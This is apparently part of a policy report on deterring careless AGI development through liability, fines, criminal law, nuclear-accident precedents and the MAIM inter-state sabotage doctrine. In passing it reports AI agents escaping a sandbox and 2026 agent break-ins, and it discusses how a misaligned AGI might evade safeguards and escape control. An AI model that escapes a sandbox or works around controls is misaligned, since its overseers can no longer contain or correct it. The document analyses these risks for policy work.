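Making rivals liable for the damage as well would not change the responsible company's own reasons for care, since it would still lose no more than $1 trillion. It would, however, give its rivals a reason to care about its safety. If a builder puts its risk of catastrophe at 1% but a rival puts it at 20%, a rival that could lose its entire $1 trillion covering the damage faces an expected loss of $200 billion. The threat therefore influences people who do not share the builder's optimism, which is an advantage over fining the builder alone.

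Friedman hopes that rivals would respond by agreeing on safety practices and outside audits, with an exemption from antitrust law if necessary. But the rivals would need some power over a company that refused, and a way to see how it works. Friedman also wants each company's share to depend on how risky it is, estimated from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue. Those figures measure a company's size, so a small careless company might pay less than a large careful one.

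Spreading the cost could make companies careless if they expected rivals to bail them out. Friedman's simplest solution is to charge the others only after the responsible company has spent everything it has. He acknowledges that the scheme achieves little if courts rarely find the responsible company liable.

### How liability can discourage testing

Ramakrishnan concludes more broadly that liability after the fact is inadequate for the most advanced AI, and "in certain respects perverse". A company that tests its model may produce evidence that the model is dangerous and that the company knew. If the model later hurts someone, the victim's lawyers can use that evidence to win the case and seek punitive damages. Makers of other dangerous products have the same incentive not to test, but regulators often require them to. The United States has no comparable requirement for AI developers, although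 society relies on them to discover most of the risks.

Strict liability would solve only part of this problem. The victim would no longer have to prove carelessness, but evidence of it could still increase the damages. A company would still have reason to avoid learning whether its model could cause harm. It might even prefer to publish the model's weights instead of offering access through its own servers, because publishing would leave no record of who used the model.

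The incentive to avoid testing is strongest for a company that intends to launch regardless of the results, such as one racing its competitors, because the test brings it little benefit and creates evidence against it. The incentive is weaker for a company that would act on bad results, since cancelling a dangerous model prevents the lawsuit. Ramakrishnan's argument is therefore most convincing for the companies that most need testing.

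He suggests several ways to reverse the incentive. Companies could owe extra damages if they failed to discover and disclose harm they had caused, or had not employed independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors could be personally liable if the company had no independent evaluators. He also suggests penalising a company for omitting a precaution that a comparable developer already used. He doubts these measures would be enough, and wants independent parties to have legal power to check developers' work before harm occurs.

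In September 2024 Ramakrishnan argued in a newspaper article, "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI", that detailed rules might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. He has since changed his mind, and says they are now emerging. Van der Merwe and colleagues already preferred regulation if forced to choose, but thought lawsuits could adapt faster than rules and were harder for the industry to influence. Those advantages remain, so courts are still a useful supplement to regulators, though a poor substitute for them when a single accident could be fatal.

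### Fines for breaking safety rules

California's SB 53 allows the state's attorney general to seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. Violations include failing to publish a required safety document, making a false statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report a critical safety incident, and breaking the company's own safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature had passed limits of $10 million and $30 million before the governor negotiated changes.

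Fines for violations do not depend on anybody getting hurt, but they are too small to deter a developer who sees no danger. If a regulator catches half of all violations, such a developer will take precautions only when the fine is more than twice their cost. For a $100 million testing programme, the fine would have to exceed $200 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

Ramakrishnan cites research finding that the damage a lawsuit does to a company's reputation is a stronger deterrent than the money it has to pay. But an offence whose maximum penalty is $1 million may look too minor to attract much publicity. California also leaves developers to write their own safety frameworks, so a developer who expects no danger can promise very little.

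A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, would require developers to take part in a federal evaluation programme and fine those who deployed an advanced system without complying at least $1 million per day, according to the text on congress.wiki. A company that did not comply for a year would owe at least $365 million.

The EU's AI Act allows fines on a similar scale or larger. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion. Even with a one-in-two chance of detection, a fine that large would make a testing programme costing hundreds of millions worthwhile.

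The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure. The European Commission can fine a developer for a negligent breach, so it does not have to prove that anyone saw the danger. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market, which might worry a leading developer more than a fine.

The 2026 break-ins could become an early case for these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers tests like these, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the Act has a large gap, because an AGI could escape during testing, before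 its developer had offered it to anyone.

### Making carelessness a crime

Existing computer crime law is poorly suited to accidental break-ins because prosecutors have to prove intent. Slabe proposes a new offence that would not require this. Prosecutors would have to show that a company had developed and deployed an AI system, even if only for internal use, and that the system caused harm above a set threshold. The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions.

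The model is a 2023 British law that makes a large organisation guilty of an offence if someone associated with it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent the fraud. The United States also has some precedents. The Supreme Court has upheld convictions of senior officers for violations they neither committed nor knew about, though it allows a defence for officers who were powerless to prevent them. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme.

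Another approach would treat an AI system as the company's employee and attribute the system's conduct to the company. Slabe objects that this would make the company's safeguards irrelevant to its guilt, and that an AI system has no state of mind for a court to attribute. He also rejects strict criminal liability, because convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation that a conviction is meant to express.

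The offence Slabe proposes would apply to negligent builders as well as reckless ones, because it depends on whether their precautions were reasonable. It might also reduce the incentive not to test. Under ordinary negligence law, the victim has to prove carelessness, so a company may benefit from keeping few records, whereas under Slabe's proposal a company without records of its safety work would struggle to defend itself. A court could also order a convicted company to withdraw a model or reform its safety programme. But prosecutors could act only after serious harm, and Slabe accepts that offences like this rarely lead to convictions.

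Reckless endangerment, a crime in many American states, does not require that anyone be harmed. Under the Model Penal Code, a person commits it by recklessly doing something that may put another person in danger of death or serious injury. Familiar examples are firing a gun into the air and driving dangerously with passengers in the car. Building a bridge from substandard materials is closer to what critics accuse AI companies of doing. Nobody has yet tested the charge against the developer of an advanced model for risking a loss of control. Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, but it concerns a user who allegedly used ChatGPT to help plan a shooting that killed two people.

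A prosecutor would have some evidence that AI executives are aware of the danger. Friedman notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the risk of an AI catastrophe at between 10% and 25%. But that estimate covers AI in general, and a court would be judging one decision by one company. The defence could argue that the risk was justified because of the possible benefits, or because a less careful rival would have built the system anyway. American courts are also reluctant to convict people of creating a danger that has never hurt anyone.

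A successful prosecution would punish executives who discuss the risk openly and spare those who sincerely dismiss it, so other executives might learn to keep quiet. The maximum penalty under the Code is a year in prison, which is little compared with the rewards of building the first AGI.

### A criminal ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it later that month. It has not become law. It would ban systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, individuals who violated the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, similar to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies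 would face forced dissolution, or the "corporate death penalty".

According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new federal department had set safety rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The limit on operations is the easiest part of the bill to obey and enforce.

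A third rule would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with even one "precursor" trait that could lead to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill lists six such traits, including the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. The criminal penalties would cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

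Criminal penalties for recklessly building a system with a banned trait, such as the ability to automate research, could deter some builders who would otherwise cause a catastrophe by mistake. If courts read the recklessness requirement as applying to the trait, prosecutors would have to show that a director consciously disregarded the risk that the system could automate research, but not that the director expected a disaster. A director who sincerely believed the system was safe could therefore still be guilty. Sincerely underestimating the system's abilities might allow a director to avoid conviction, but abilities are easier to measure than hidden goals.

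Closing the company would also take away the prize for winning, however large. Personal punishment is harder to treat as a business expense than a fine of $1 million.

Reason mainly objects that the bill would outlaw systems that already exist. When the sponsors introduced it, they said today's models can automate research and break into computers, and both are on their list of banned traits. Companies that already own such systems could avoid punishment only if the law gave them time to surrender or modify them. The planned department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests one way to do this.

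The ban on possession would also discourage companies from testing finished models, unless the law protected those that promptly reported finding a listed trait. Such a finding would be evidence of the company's own crime. Ramakrishnan sees the same incentive to avoid testing in civil liability, where the penalty is damages rather than prison.

The sponsors may accept a narrower bill. In November 2026 Casar said that a "skinny bill" against AI systems that build better AI systems would be a priority for the new Congress and might attract Republican support. Either version would mainly threaten people and companies that American courts can reach. For everyone else, the original bill relies on international agreements and export controls.

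## How nuclear powers dealt with accidents and careless custody

Nuclear weapons provide the closest historical test of whether threats prevent mistakes. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union deterred each other from attacking, but both feared that an accident would start a war neither had chosen. Later, American experts debated whether to threaten states that guarded their nuclear material badly.

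### How an accident could start a war

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), "Accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." A meteor on a radar screen could start a war only if it led somebody to decide to attack, so Schelling thought deterrence had to cover accidental war too.

A government calmly deciding whether to attack compares war with peace. After a false alarm, it may instead compare starting a war now with suffering a worse one in an hour. It may strike because it thinks the other side is about to, and the other side may strike because it expects that.

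Suppose a government would lose 60 by striking first, 100 by waiting if its rival then attacks, and nothing if nobody attacks. It does better to strike first if it thinks an attack is more than 60% likely. If the rival builds weapons that can survive a first strike and hit back, the government might lose 80 by striking first, and the threshold rises to 80%. But if the rival builds weapons that are useful only for a surprise attack, the government might lose 150 if it waits and is attacked, and the threshold falls to 40%, so a more frightening arsenal can make accidental war more likely.

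Schelling favoured submarines, mobile missiles and underground silos because they can survive an attack and so don't have to launch at the first warning. If each side knows that the other can wait, both have less reason to strike quickly. He argued that keeping armed bombers in the air might cause more accidents than keeping them on the ground but still make accidental war less likely.

Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence* applies the same reasoning to the outbreak of the First World War. In a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026), Schelling describes how railways and army reserves made mobilisation hard and dangerous to stop once it had begun. Countries took the same steps to prepare for war as they would have taken to start one, so their neighbours could not tell which they were doing.

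Governments can also use the danger of an accident as a threat, as Schelling explained in "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960). A government's threat to start a nuclear war over a small dispute is hard to believe, because the government would be destroying itself. It is more believable that the government would take a step that creates some risk of a war nobody wants. Similarly, a passenger who starts rocking a boat may convince the others, even though they wouldn't believe a threat to capsize it and drown everyone.

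If each side would lose 1,000 in a war and a stand-off carries a 0.6% chance of war, each side has an expected loss of 6. A government with 8 at stake will accept that risk, while a rival with only 4 at stake will back down. The rival backs down because an accident could start a war, but deterrence does nothing to prevent that accident. A government that relies on such threats even has a reason to leave some of the danger in place.

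### Near-accidents in American forces

The political scientist Scott Sagan searched American military records for near-accidents and published the results in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Some of the most alarming near-accidents happened during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

Around midnight on 25 October, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at what turned out to be a black bear climbing the fence and raised the sabotage alarm, which also alerted other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring mistake set off the alarm for a Soviet attack instead, according to Racket's *The Duluth, Minnesota, Bear That Could've Started Nuclear War*. Pilots started their engines, believing war had begun, and a commander telephoned Duluth to check. The planes carried nuclear weapons, and a commander had to drive onto the runway to stop them, according to NTI's *When a Bear Almost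 Set off WWIII*.

At 4 a.m. on 26 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the US Air Force launched a long-range missile over the Pacific from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. It was a test scheduled before the crisis, and leaders in Washington did not know about it. *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Sagan and Waltz, 2003) adds that the air force had just put nuclear warheads on the other nine test missiles at the base. Nobody responsible had considered that Soviet intelligence might learn of the warheads and mistake the test for an attack. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) notes that, fortunately, the Soviet Union did not yet have a satellite that could detect launches.

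Sagan's explanation starts from Perrow's theory of normal accidents, which others have since applied to the Hugging Face break-in. The theory concerns systems whose parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot quickly understand (interactive complexity), and whose steps follow each other so quickly that there is little time to catch a mistake (tight coupling). At Volk Field, a wiring fault turned a report of an intruder into a report of war, and the pilots had orders to take off at once.

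Adding safeguards can make such a system more complex. The United States had a radar station at Thule in Greenland to warn of Soviet missiles. If the station went silent, commanders would not know whether the cause was an attack or a broken connection, so the air force kept a B-52 bomber circling overhead to check. According to Sagan, nobody at headquarters imagined that the bomber might crash and set off one of the thermonuclear weapons it carried, which would have looked like a Soviet attack.

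In 1968 a bomber carrying four nuclear bombs crashed near Thule, contaminating the area but causing no nuclear explosion. The next day, the United States stopped keeping armed bombers in the air, according to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*. But the air force continued planning to fly them over Thule in future crises.

Sagan also blames politics inside the military. Commanders find it easier and cheaper to blame an operator than to change a procedure, so operators have good reason not to report mistakes. During the Cuban crisis, officers at a base in Montana rigged their missiles so they could launch them without anyone else's approval. During the later investigation, somebody altered the evidence to keep senior commanders from finding out. Penalties for careless AI development might encourage similar concealment.

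### Did the fear of retaliation make the weapons safer?

Forces kept ready for retaliation are more prone to accidents. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes Sagan on a dilemma that the political scientist Peter Feaver named. Political leaders wanted weapons that would always work when ordered and never go off otherwise. Each change that makes a weapon quicker to use also tends to make an unintended explosion more likely.

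Early American bombs kept their nuclear material in a separate capsule until somebody armed them. By 1958 the military was introducing weapons with the material already inside. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, dismissed the risk of an accidental detonation as a "negligible factor" because of the weapons' safety features. In 1961, a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and one of its hydrogen bombs went through every arming step except one. In an interview excerpted by the History News Network, the journalist Eric Schlosser said that a single switch prevented a full-scale thermonuclear explosion.

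Sagan argued in *On the Brink*, his 2013 review of Schlosser's book, that no sensible goal for the American arsenal required keeping more than a thousand weapons ready for immediate launch.

Kenneth Waltz, Sagan's opponent in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that deterrence gives nuclear states every incentive to look after their weapons, because they "will not want to risk retaliation" if a warhead hits another country by accident. The record partly supports him. No accident has caused a nuclear explosion, and in several crashes at least some of the safety devices worked. Fear of accidents, theft and unauthorised use also led the United States to tighten control of its weapons, according to a history published by the National Security Archive.

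But the incentive Waltz describes applies mainly to national leaders, and many of the near-accidents began with people far below them, such as the staff at Vandenberg, who were keeping to a schedule. The incentive also depends on leaders taking the danger seriously. The Joint Chiefs had as much reason as anyone to fear a nuclear war, but that fear could not make them more careful about a risk they considered negligible.

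The safety record so far cannot settle the debate between Sagan and Waltz. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls it unfair because Sagan has to be right only once, while Waltz has to be right every time. If each serious crisis carried a 2% chance of accidental war, the chance of at least one such war would pass 50% by the 35th crisis.

Sagan expects newer nuclear powers to have more accidents. In the 1950s the superpowers had hours to check whether a warning was false, and this did not fall below ten minutes until the 1970s. India and Pakistan share a border, so they have had very little time from the start. Secret weapons programmes also escape outside scrutiny, and poor countries may build cruder bombs. United Nations inspectors in Iraq found a design so unstable that one of them thought a rifle bullet could set it off. If AGI spreads in the same way, later builders may have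 less money for safety and more reason to hide their work.

### Locks, hotlines and advance notice

The nuclear powers' main defences against accidents worked without the threat of punishment. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks (permissive action links) for American nuclear weapons in Europe. Nobody can arm a locked weapon without the code, so the lock stops a thief, a rebellious officer or a crew acting on a false alarm, whatever they intend and however little they fear punishment. It deters the thief by making the weapon useless to him, which is called deterrence by denial, while it simply prevents the crew from arming the weapon. Later weapons also had explosives less likely to go off in a fire or a crash.

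Other measures made accidents easier to explain. Schelling had suggested in 1960 that a country could tell its enemy about an accident at once and ask it not to act until the facts were clear. In 1963 the superpowers set up the hotline, a direct link between their governments. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion. A 1988 agreement has required each to give at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile, even for a test like the one at Vandenberg.

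Advance notice of a launch helps only if it reaches the right people. In 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for an American missile launched from a submarine. Norway had announced the launch, but nobody had told the operators.

These agreements set no penalty for having an accident. A government is safer if it reports an accident quickly, because the other side is then less likely to mistake it for an attack. An AI company that reports an accident may gain nothing and be sued, so the promise not to punish those who report matters more for AI.

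Schelling also pointed out that safety costs money. Having fewer weapons may not reduce accidents if governments also cut spending on communications and controls.

### Should states pay for careless custody?

Threats of retaliation have little effect on terrorists who want a nuclear catastrophe. But terrorists would almost certainly have to get their uranium or plutonium from a state, and states are easier to threaten. Robert Gallucci, a former diplomat who had led American nuclear negotiations with North Korea, therefore proposed "expanded deterrence" in *Averting Nuclear Catastrophe* (Gallucci 2006). The United States would threaten to retaliate against states that terrorists got their weapons or material from, even if those states had leaked the material inadvertently.

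*Deterrence of Nuclear Terror* (2011) calls a similar proposal a "negligence doctrine". Under this doctrine, if investigators could trace the material used in an attack, the United States would retaliate against the state that had failed to secure it. The article compares this to the law that can hold gun owners liable for the harm that follows when they lend a gun to someone known to be incompetent.

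Kennedy had made a comparable threat during the Cuban crisis, when he said that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack. He made no exception for a launch that Moscow had not ordered, which gave Soviet leaders a strong reason to keep control of the missiles.

The negligence doctrine is meant to deter carelessness, but it penalizes a government only after a catastrophe. Suppose a government thinks there is a one in 10,000 chance each year that a theft of its nuclear material will lead to an attack that is traced back to it. Avoiding retaliation that would cost it $1 trillion is then worth only $100 million a year, though that could still pay for a lot of security. The article reports that removing enough uranium for one bomb from Yugoslavia and making it unusable in weapons cost about $7.5 million.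 But a government that considers theft impossible would see no reason to spend anything to avoid retaliation.

The security analyst Michael Levi objected that threatening careless states would damage the cooperation needed to secure their material. A government that discovers a theft is often the only one that knows what is missing and who had access to it. If admitting the theft could lead to bombing, it might keep quiet while the material was still recoverable. It might also refuse to let foreign experts inspect its stores, since anything they found could be used as evidence of negligence.

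The threat of retaliation is also hard to believe when the careless state has nuclear weapons. Few people would expect the United States to bomb Russia because thieves had robbed a Russian laboratory. Even against a weaker country, retaliation would mostly kill people who had nothing to do with guarding uranium.

No government is known to have adopted the negligence doctrine. American officials have instead warned that they would hold states that help nuclear terrorists "fully accountable". Robert Litwak's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism*, published by the Wilson Center, describes it as highly contentious whether this warning should apply to negligent states such as Pakistan. Litwak calls the phrase "calculatedly ambiguous" and says it does not commit the United States to retaliate. He also thinks advertising the ability to trace nuclear material could make governments more careful. The analyst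 Alexis Schlotterback argues that deterrence does not need an explicit policy, since a state whose material ended up in a terrorist bomb might not be excused for poor security.

Governments adopted agreements that treat deliberate and careless actors differently. According to New Paradigms Forum's *U.S. Leadership and Security Against Nuclear Terrorism*, a 2005 United Nations convention requires countries to make nuclear terrorism a crime. A 2005 amendment to another treaty requires them to protect nuclear material and facilities used for peaceful purposes. Neither agreement authorises an attack on a country that fails to comply.

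President Obama then started a series of nuclear security summits, held from 2010 to 2016. The official who led the effort writes in AFSA's *The Nuclear Security Summits* that the organisers identified some 50 countries, which hold more than 98% of the world's weapons-usable highly enriched uranium. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) urged the United States to bring heads of state together again to close the remaining gaps. So the nearest precedent for states punishing each other's recklessness is a proposal that governments passed over in favour of shared rules and practical help.

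### Where the comparison with AGI fails

In some ways nuclear weapons were an easier problem. Everybody who handled one knew that it could destroy a city, whereas an AGI's builder may believe that the system is harmless. After a nuclear accident, people also usually had time to decide whether to go to war, and threats could influence that decision. With a misaligned AGI, the last human decision that matters may be to switch it on, before anything has visibly gone wrong.

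A nuclear weapon also has no goals of its own. Schlosser calls the Goldsboro bombs "dumb machines" that could not tell a person pulling the release cord from the forces of the plane breaking apart. This nearly caused a disaster, but it meant the bomb would never try to get past its last switch. A misaligned AGI might look for a way around every safeguard, as OpenAI's much weaker agents did when they escaped from their sandbox. So the fact that locks have worked on nuclear weapons is only weak evidence that similar controls would hold an AGI.

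Most nuclear accidents would not have destroyed the country responsible. An explosion at Goldsboro could have killed a huge number of people, but the American government would have survived to investigate, punish anyone negligent and redesign the bomb. Only an accident that started a general nuclear war would have prevented this. An AGI that escaped permanently might leave nobody able to learn from the mistake.

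Careless custody has a closer counterpart in AI, because thieves could steal the weights of a dangerous model from a laboratory with poor security. An inventory can reveal that uranium is missing, but someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the laboratory may not know that it has anything to report.

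## Threats of sabotage between states

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project while it is still under way. MAIM would therefore take effect before a catastrophe, unlike the proposed retaliation for carelessly guarded uranium. The proposal is mainly meant to stop one superpower from dominating the others, but sabotage could also prevent accidents, because a wrecked project cannot produce an AI that escapes control.

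### How the threat is supposed to work

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe two reasons for a state to fear a rival's superintelligence. The rival may be able to use it to neutralise everyone else's nuclear weapons and dictate terms, or the rival may lose control of it and everyone may die. A state that takes either possibility seriously has a reason to stop the project, even if it doesn't know which is more likely.

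Sabotage would start with espionage. Hendrycks and colleagues say that one undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on projects at most AI companies. Spies would look for "destabilizing" projects, and the paper's main example is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human help. Suppose a project runs 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if overall progress were only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. According to the paper, a state attempting this at full speed would probably lose control, even with the best existing safeguards.

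A state that discovers such a project can respond with increasingly severe attacks:

| Step | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reads developers' messages and gets into their devices and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Steals model weights, degrades training runs or makes chips fail more often |
| Overt cyberattack | Deletes code, or hacks data centres or the power plants that supply them |
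| Physical attack | Strikes data centres or their power plants |
| Wider hostilities | Attacks many data centres, or threatens things unrelated to AI |

Governments are expected to hold back from recursive self-improvement, because they have little reason to start it if they know rivals can sabotage it before it finishes. Hendrycks and colleagues think that AI projects are already vulnerable enough for this deterrence to work, and that states only have to recognise this vulnerability.

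"Superintelligence Strategy" still recommends some preparation. Rivals should discuss the ladder of increasingly severe attacks in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a war. They should build data centres far from cities and let each other inspect them. They should also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences and so remain vulnerable to each other.

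### Why sabotage can stop careless builders

Under MAIM, states respond to the AI project itself, so they can act before a disaster. Hendrycks and colleagues worry particularly about governments that gamble knowingly. Before the first atomic test in 1945, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Officials racing to build superintelligence might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control because they think falling behind a rival would be worse. Other countries would share that risk, and they could sabotage the project to avoid it.

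The threat of sabotage also deters a builder who sees no danger. The careless builder in the earlier payoff model put the risk of catastrophe at 1% and expected a payoff of 89. If its project costs 30, it gives up once it thinks rivals have more than a 66% chance of destroying the project before launch. If it were certain that its system was safe, it would expect 100 and give up at 70%, so complete confidence raises the threshold only slightly. By contrast, a penalty triggered by catastrophe would have to exceed 5,900 to deter the builder who sees a 1% risk, and no such penalty would deter one who sees no risk.

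Even if the threat of sabotage fails to deter the builder, the sabotage itself can prevent the accidental creation of unaligned AGI, much as coded locks on nuclear weapons prevent accidents.

However, the threat of sabotage depends on a rival government believing that superintelligence is possible and close, and that it would bring either domination or disaster. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, expects China to follow American projects closely and doubts that American companies can keep its spies out. But it notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. A government that thinks its rival is wasting money has no reason to interfere, so MAIM cannot stop a careless builder if the foreign government watching it is also complacent.

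### Red lines that a builder can approach gradually

A nuclear launch is hard to mistake for anything else, but AI research becomes automated gradually. David Abecassis, who wrote a checklist of the conditions for deterrence for MIRI, argues that a state could therefore advance in steps too small to justify an attack. The state would not need a separate project to automate AI research, because a model that programs better is usually better at AI research too. Developers can also extend a model's abilities after training in ways they did not foresee, and a foreign government would know even less than they do.

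Wildeford and Delaney raise the same problem in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled, which would put it at an awkward intermediate stage, beyond ordinary help with programming but far short of a recursion.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a huge fleet of AI systems designing their successors is a clear enough line. They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, but nobody has tested them by taking down the power grid. Laws that use vague words such as "reasonable" also influence behaviour. Hendrycks and Khoja accept, however, that a threshold as empty as "AGI" would not work.

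An attack on a power grid is a good example of a deliberate act that threats can deter, because a state that shuts off another country's electricity knows what it is doing. The threshold for recursive self-improvement is vague, which makes it much easier to cross by accident. A laboratory that hands over a little more of its research to AI systems each month may never decide to start the process, and its own government may not know how much it has automated.

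Hendrycks and Khoja say that if talks fail to make the line clear, early acts of sabotage can warn a builder that it has gone too far, without anyone having to prove who was responsible. That is true if the builder realises it has been attacked. But *Superintelligence Strategy* favours covert attacks partly because training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which helps to hide the cause. A laboratory that blames a software bug will restart the run without learning that anyone objected to it.

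Abecassis also finds the argument for inspections circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade a rival to accept inspectors, but without inspectors a state may not know when to carry out the threat. Jason Ross Arnold doubts that spies can see enough. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states can begin with whatever their spies provide and move towards formal inspections as mutual fear makes them attractive. This seems possible, but the system would be least reliable at the start, when governments had the least practice judging what their spies found.

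Speed is another source of disagreement. Abecassis says a recursion could be over before anyone detected it and responded. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have it taking months or years, but they would consider an earlier red line if it turned out to be faster.

### Delay and the size of the prize

An attack may slow a project without ending it. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so Abecassis expects them to notice interference and go back to a saved version. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. A worm aimed at AI chips would have to work on different kinds of hardware in different companies' buildings, and the owners could stop it spreading by cutting the power.

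In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects. Both projects slowed, but no combination of spying, cyberattacks and missile strikes halted them. Abecassis acknowledges that this is a small sample, and the results of such games depend on what the organisers assume about sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja point to greater weaknesses. The most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that owners cannot easily put them underground. *Superintelligence Strategy* estimates that burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Cutting off chips or destroying buildings therefore looks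 more promising than corrupting a training run, though both are more likely to provoke a war.

Delay would still help to prevent accidents. If each successful attack set a project back four months and attackers succeeded twice a year, a project with one year of work left would take three. The sabotage would be worthwhile if researchers spent the two extra years learning how to make the system safe. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only to delay superintelligence for some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify.

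Deterring a project is harder than delaying it because the prize is so large. In a commentary on MAIM, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, wrote that a state is in essentially the same position whether it halts its project or a rival sabotages it, since it loses the project either way. A state that tries and fails is worse off only by what it spent. If superintelligence is worth 10,000 to a state and the project costs 100, trying is worthwhile as long as the chance of escaping sabotage is above 1%.

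Deterrence is easier for a government that closes careless companies on its own territory, because those companies can avoid closure by being careful. Under MAIM, even a careful attempt to build superintelligence alarms rivals, so a state that wants superintelligence may see no acceptable way to pursue it.

Abecassis concludes that threatening only the AI project is too weak a deterrent, and that states would have to threaten things unrelated to AI. That would replace deterrence by denial with deterrence by punishment and make escalation more likely. Leaders who dislike risk might still hold back rather than lose an enormous investment, even if the average payoff favoured trying. But if they thought a rival would otherwise dominate them permanently, they might take risks they would normally refuse.

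Hendrycks and Khoja don't believe a state would continue its project if it expected a strong response. If it did, they think MAIM would still help, because the state would have to spend money protecting the project and would confirm its rivals' suspicions by refusing inspections. The rivals could then "justifiably consider sober next steps". This is a reasonable case for having a range of increasingly severe responses, but it offers less reassurance about the most severe ones, where the next step may be a war between nuclear powers.

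### Would one nuclear power attack another's project?

A state that threatens sabotage may fear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Most people also consider training an AI system legitimate and firing missiles at a data centre outrageous, so a government would struggle to justify such an attack.

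Hendrycks and Khoja say attitudes could change, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Intelligence agencies already spy on foreign technology companies, and military hackers already prepare attacks on them. This makes the lower steps of the escalation ladder believable, but it is weak evidence that a government would bomb a nuclear-armed rival.

The precedents also suggest that states are more willing to attack weaker countries. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before China had a bomb, but never did. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear development, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

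In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out the variables that might tempt a state to go to war over AGI, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to a rival. According to the newsletter Import AI, their work implies that war becomes more likely if leaders believe in powerful AI. The newsletter describes this as a dilemma for experts, who would normally want to tell policymakers how much AI could change the world. The same dilemma applies to warnings about accidents, because a government that learns how dangerous AGI could be has more reason both to make its own companies careful and to attack another state's.

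In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues also gave reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not work, and it is hard to imagine a state fighting a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. But Rendall and colleagues think war could become more likely if a rival's systems were visibly improving themselves at great speed. The United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and a government might take that risk again to avoid falling permanently behind. Taiwan makes much of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race could also make a war over the island more likely.

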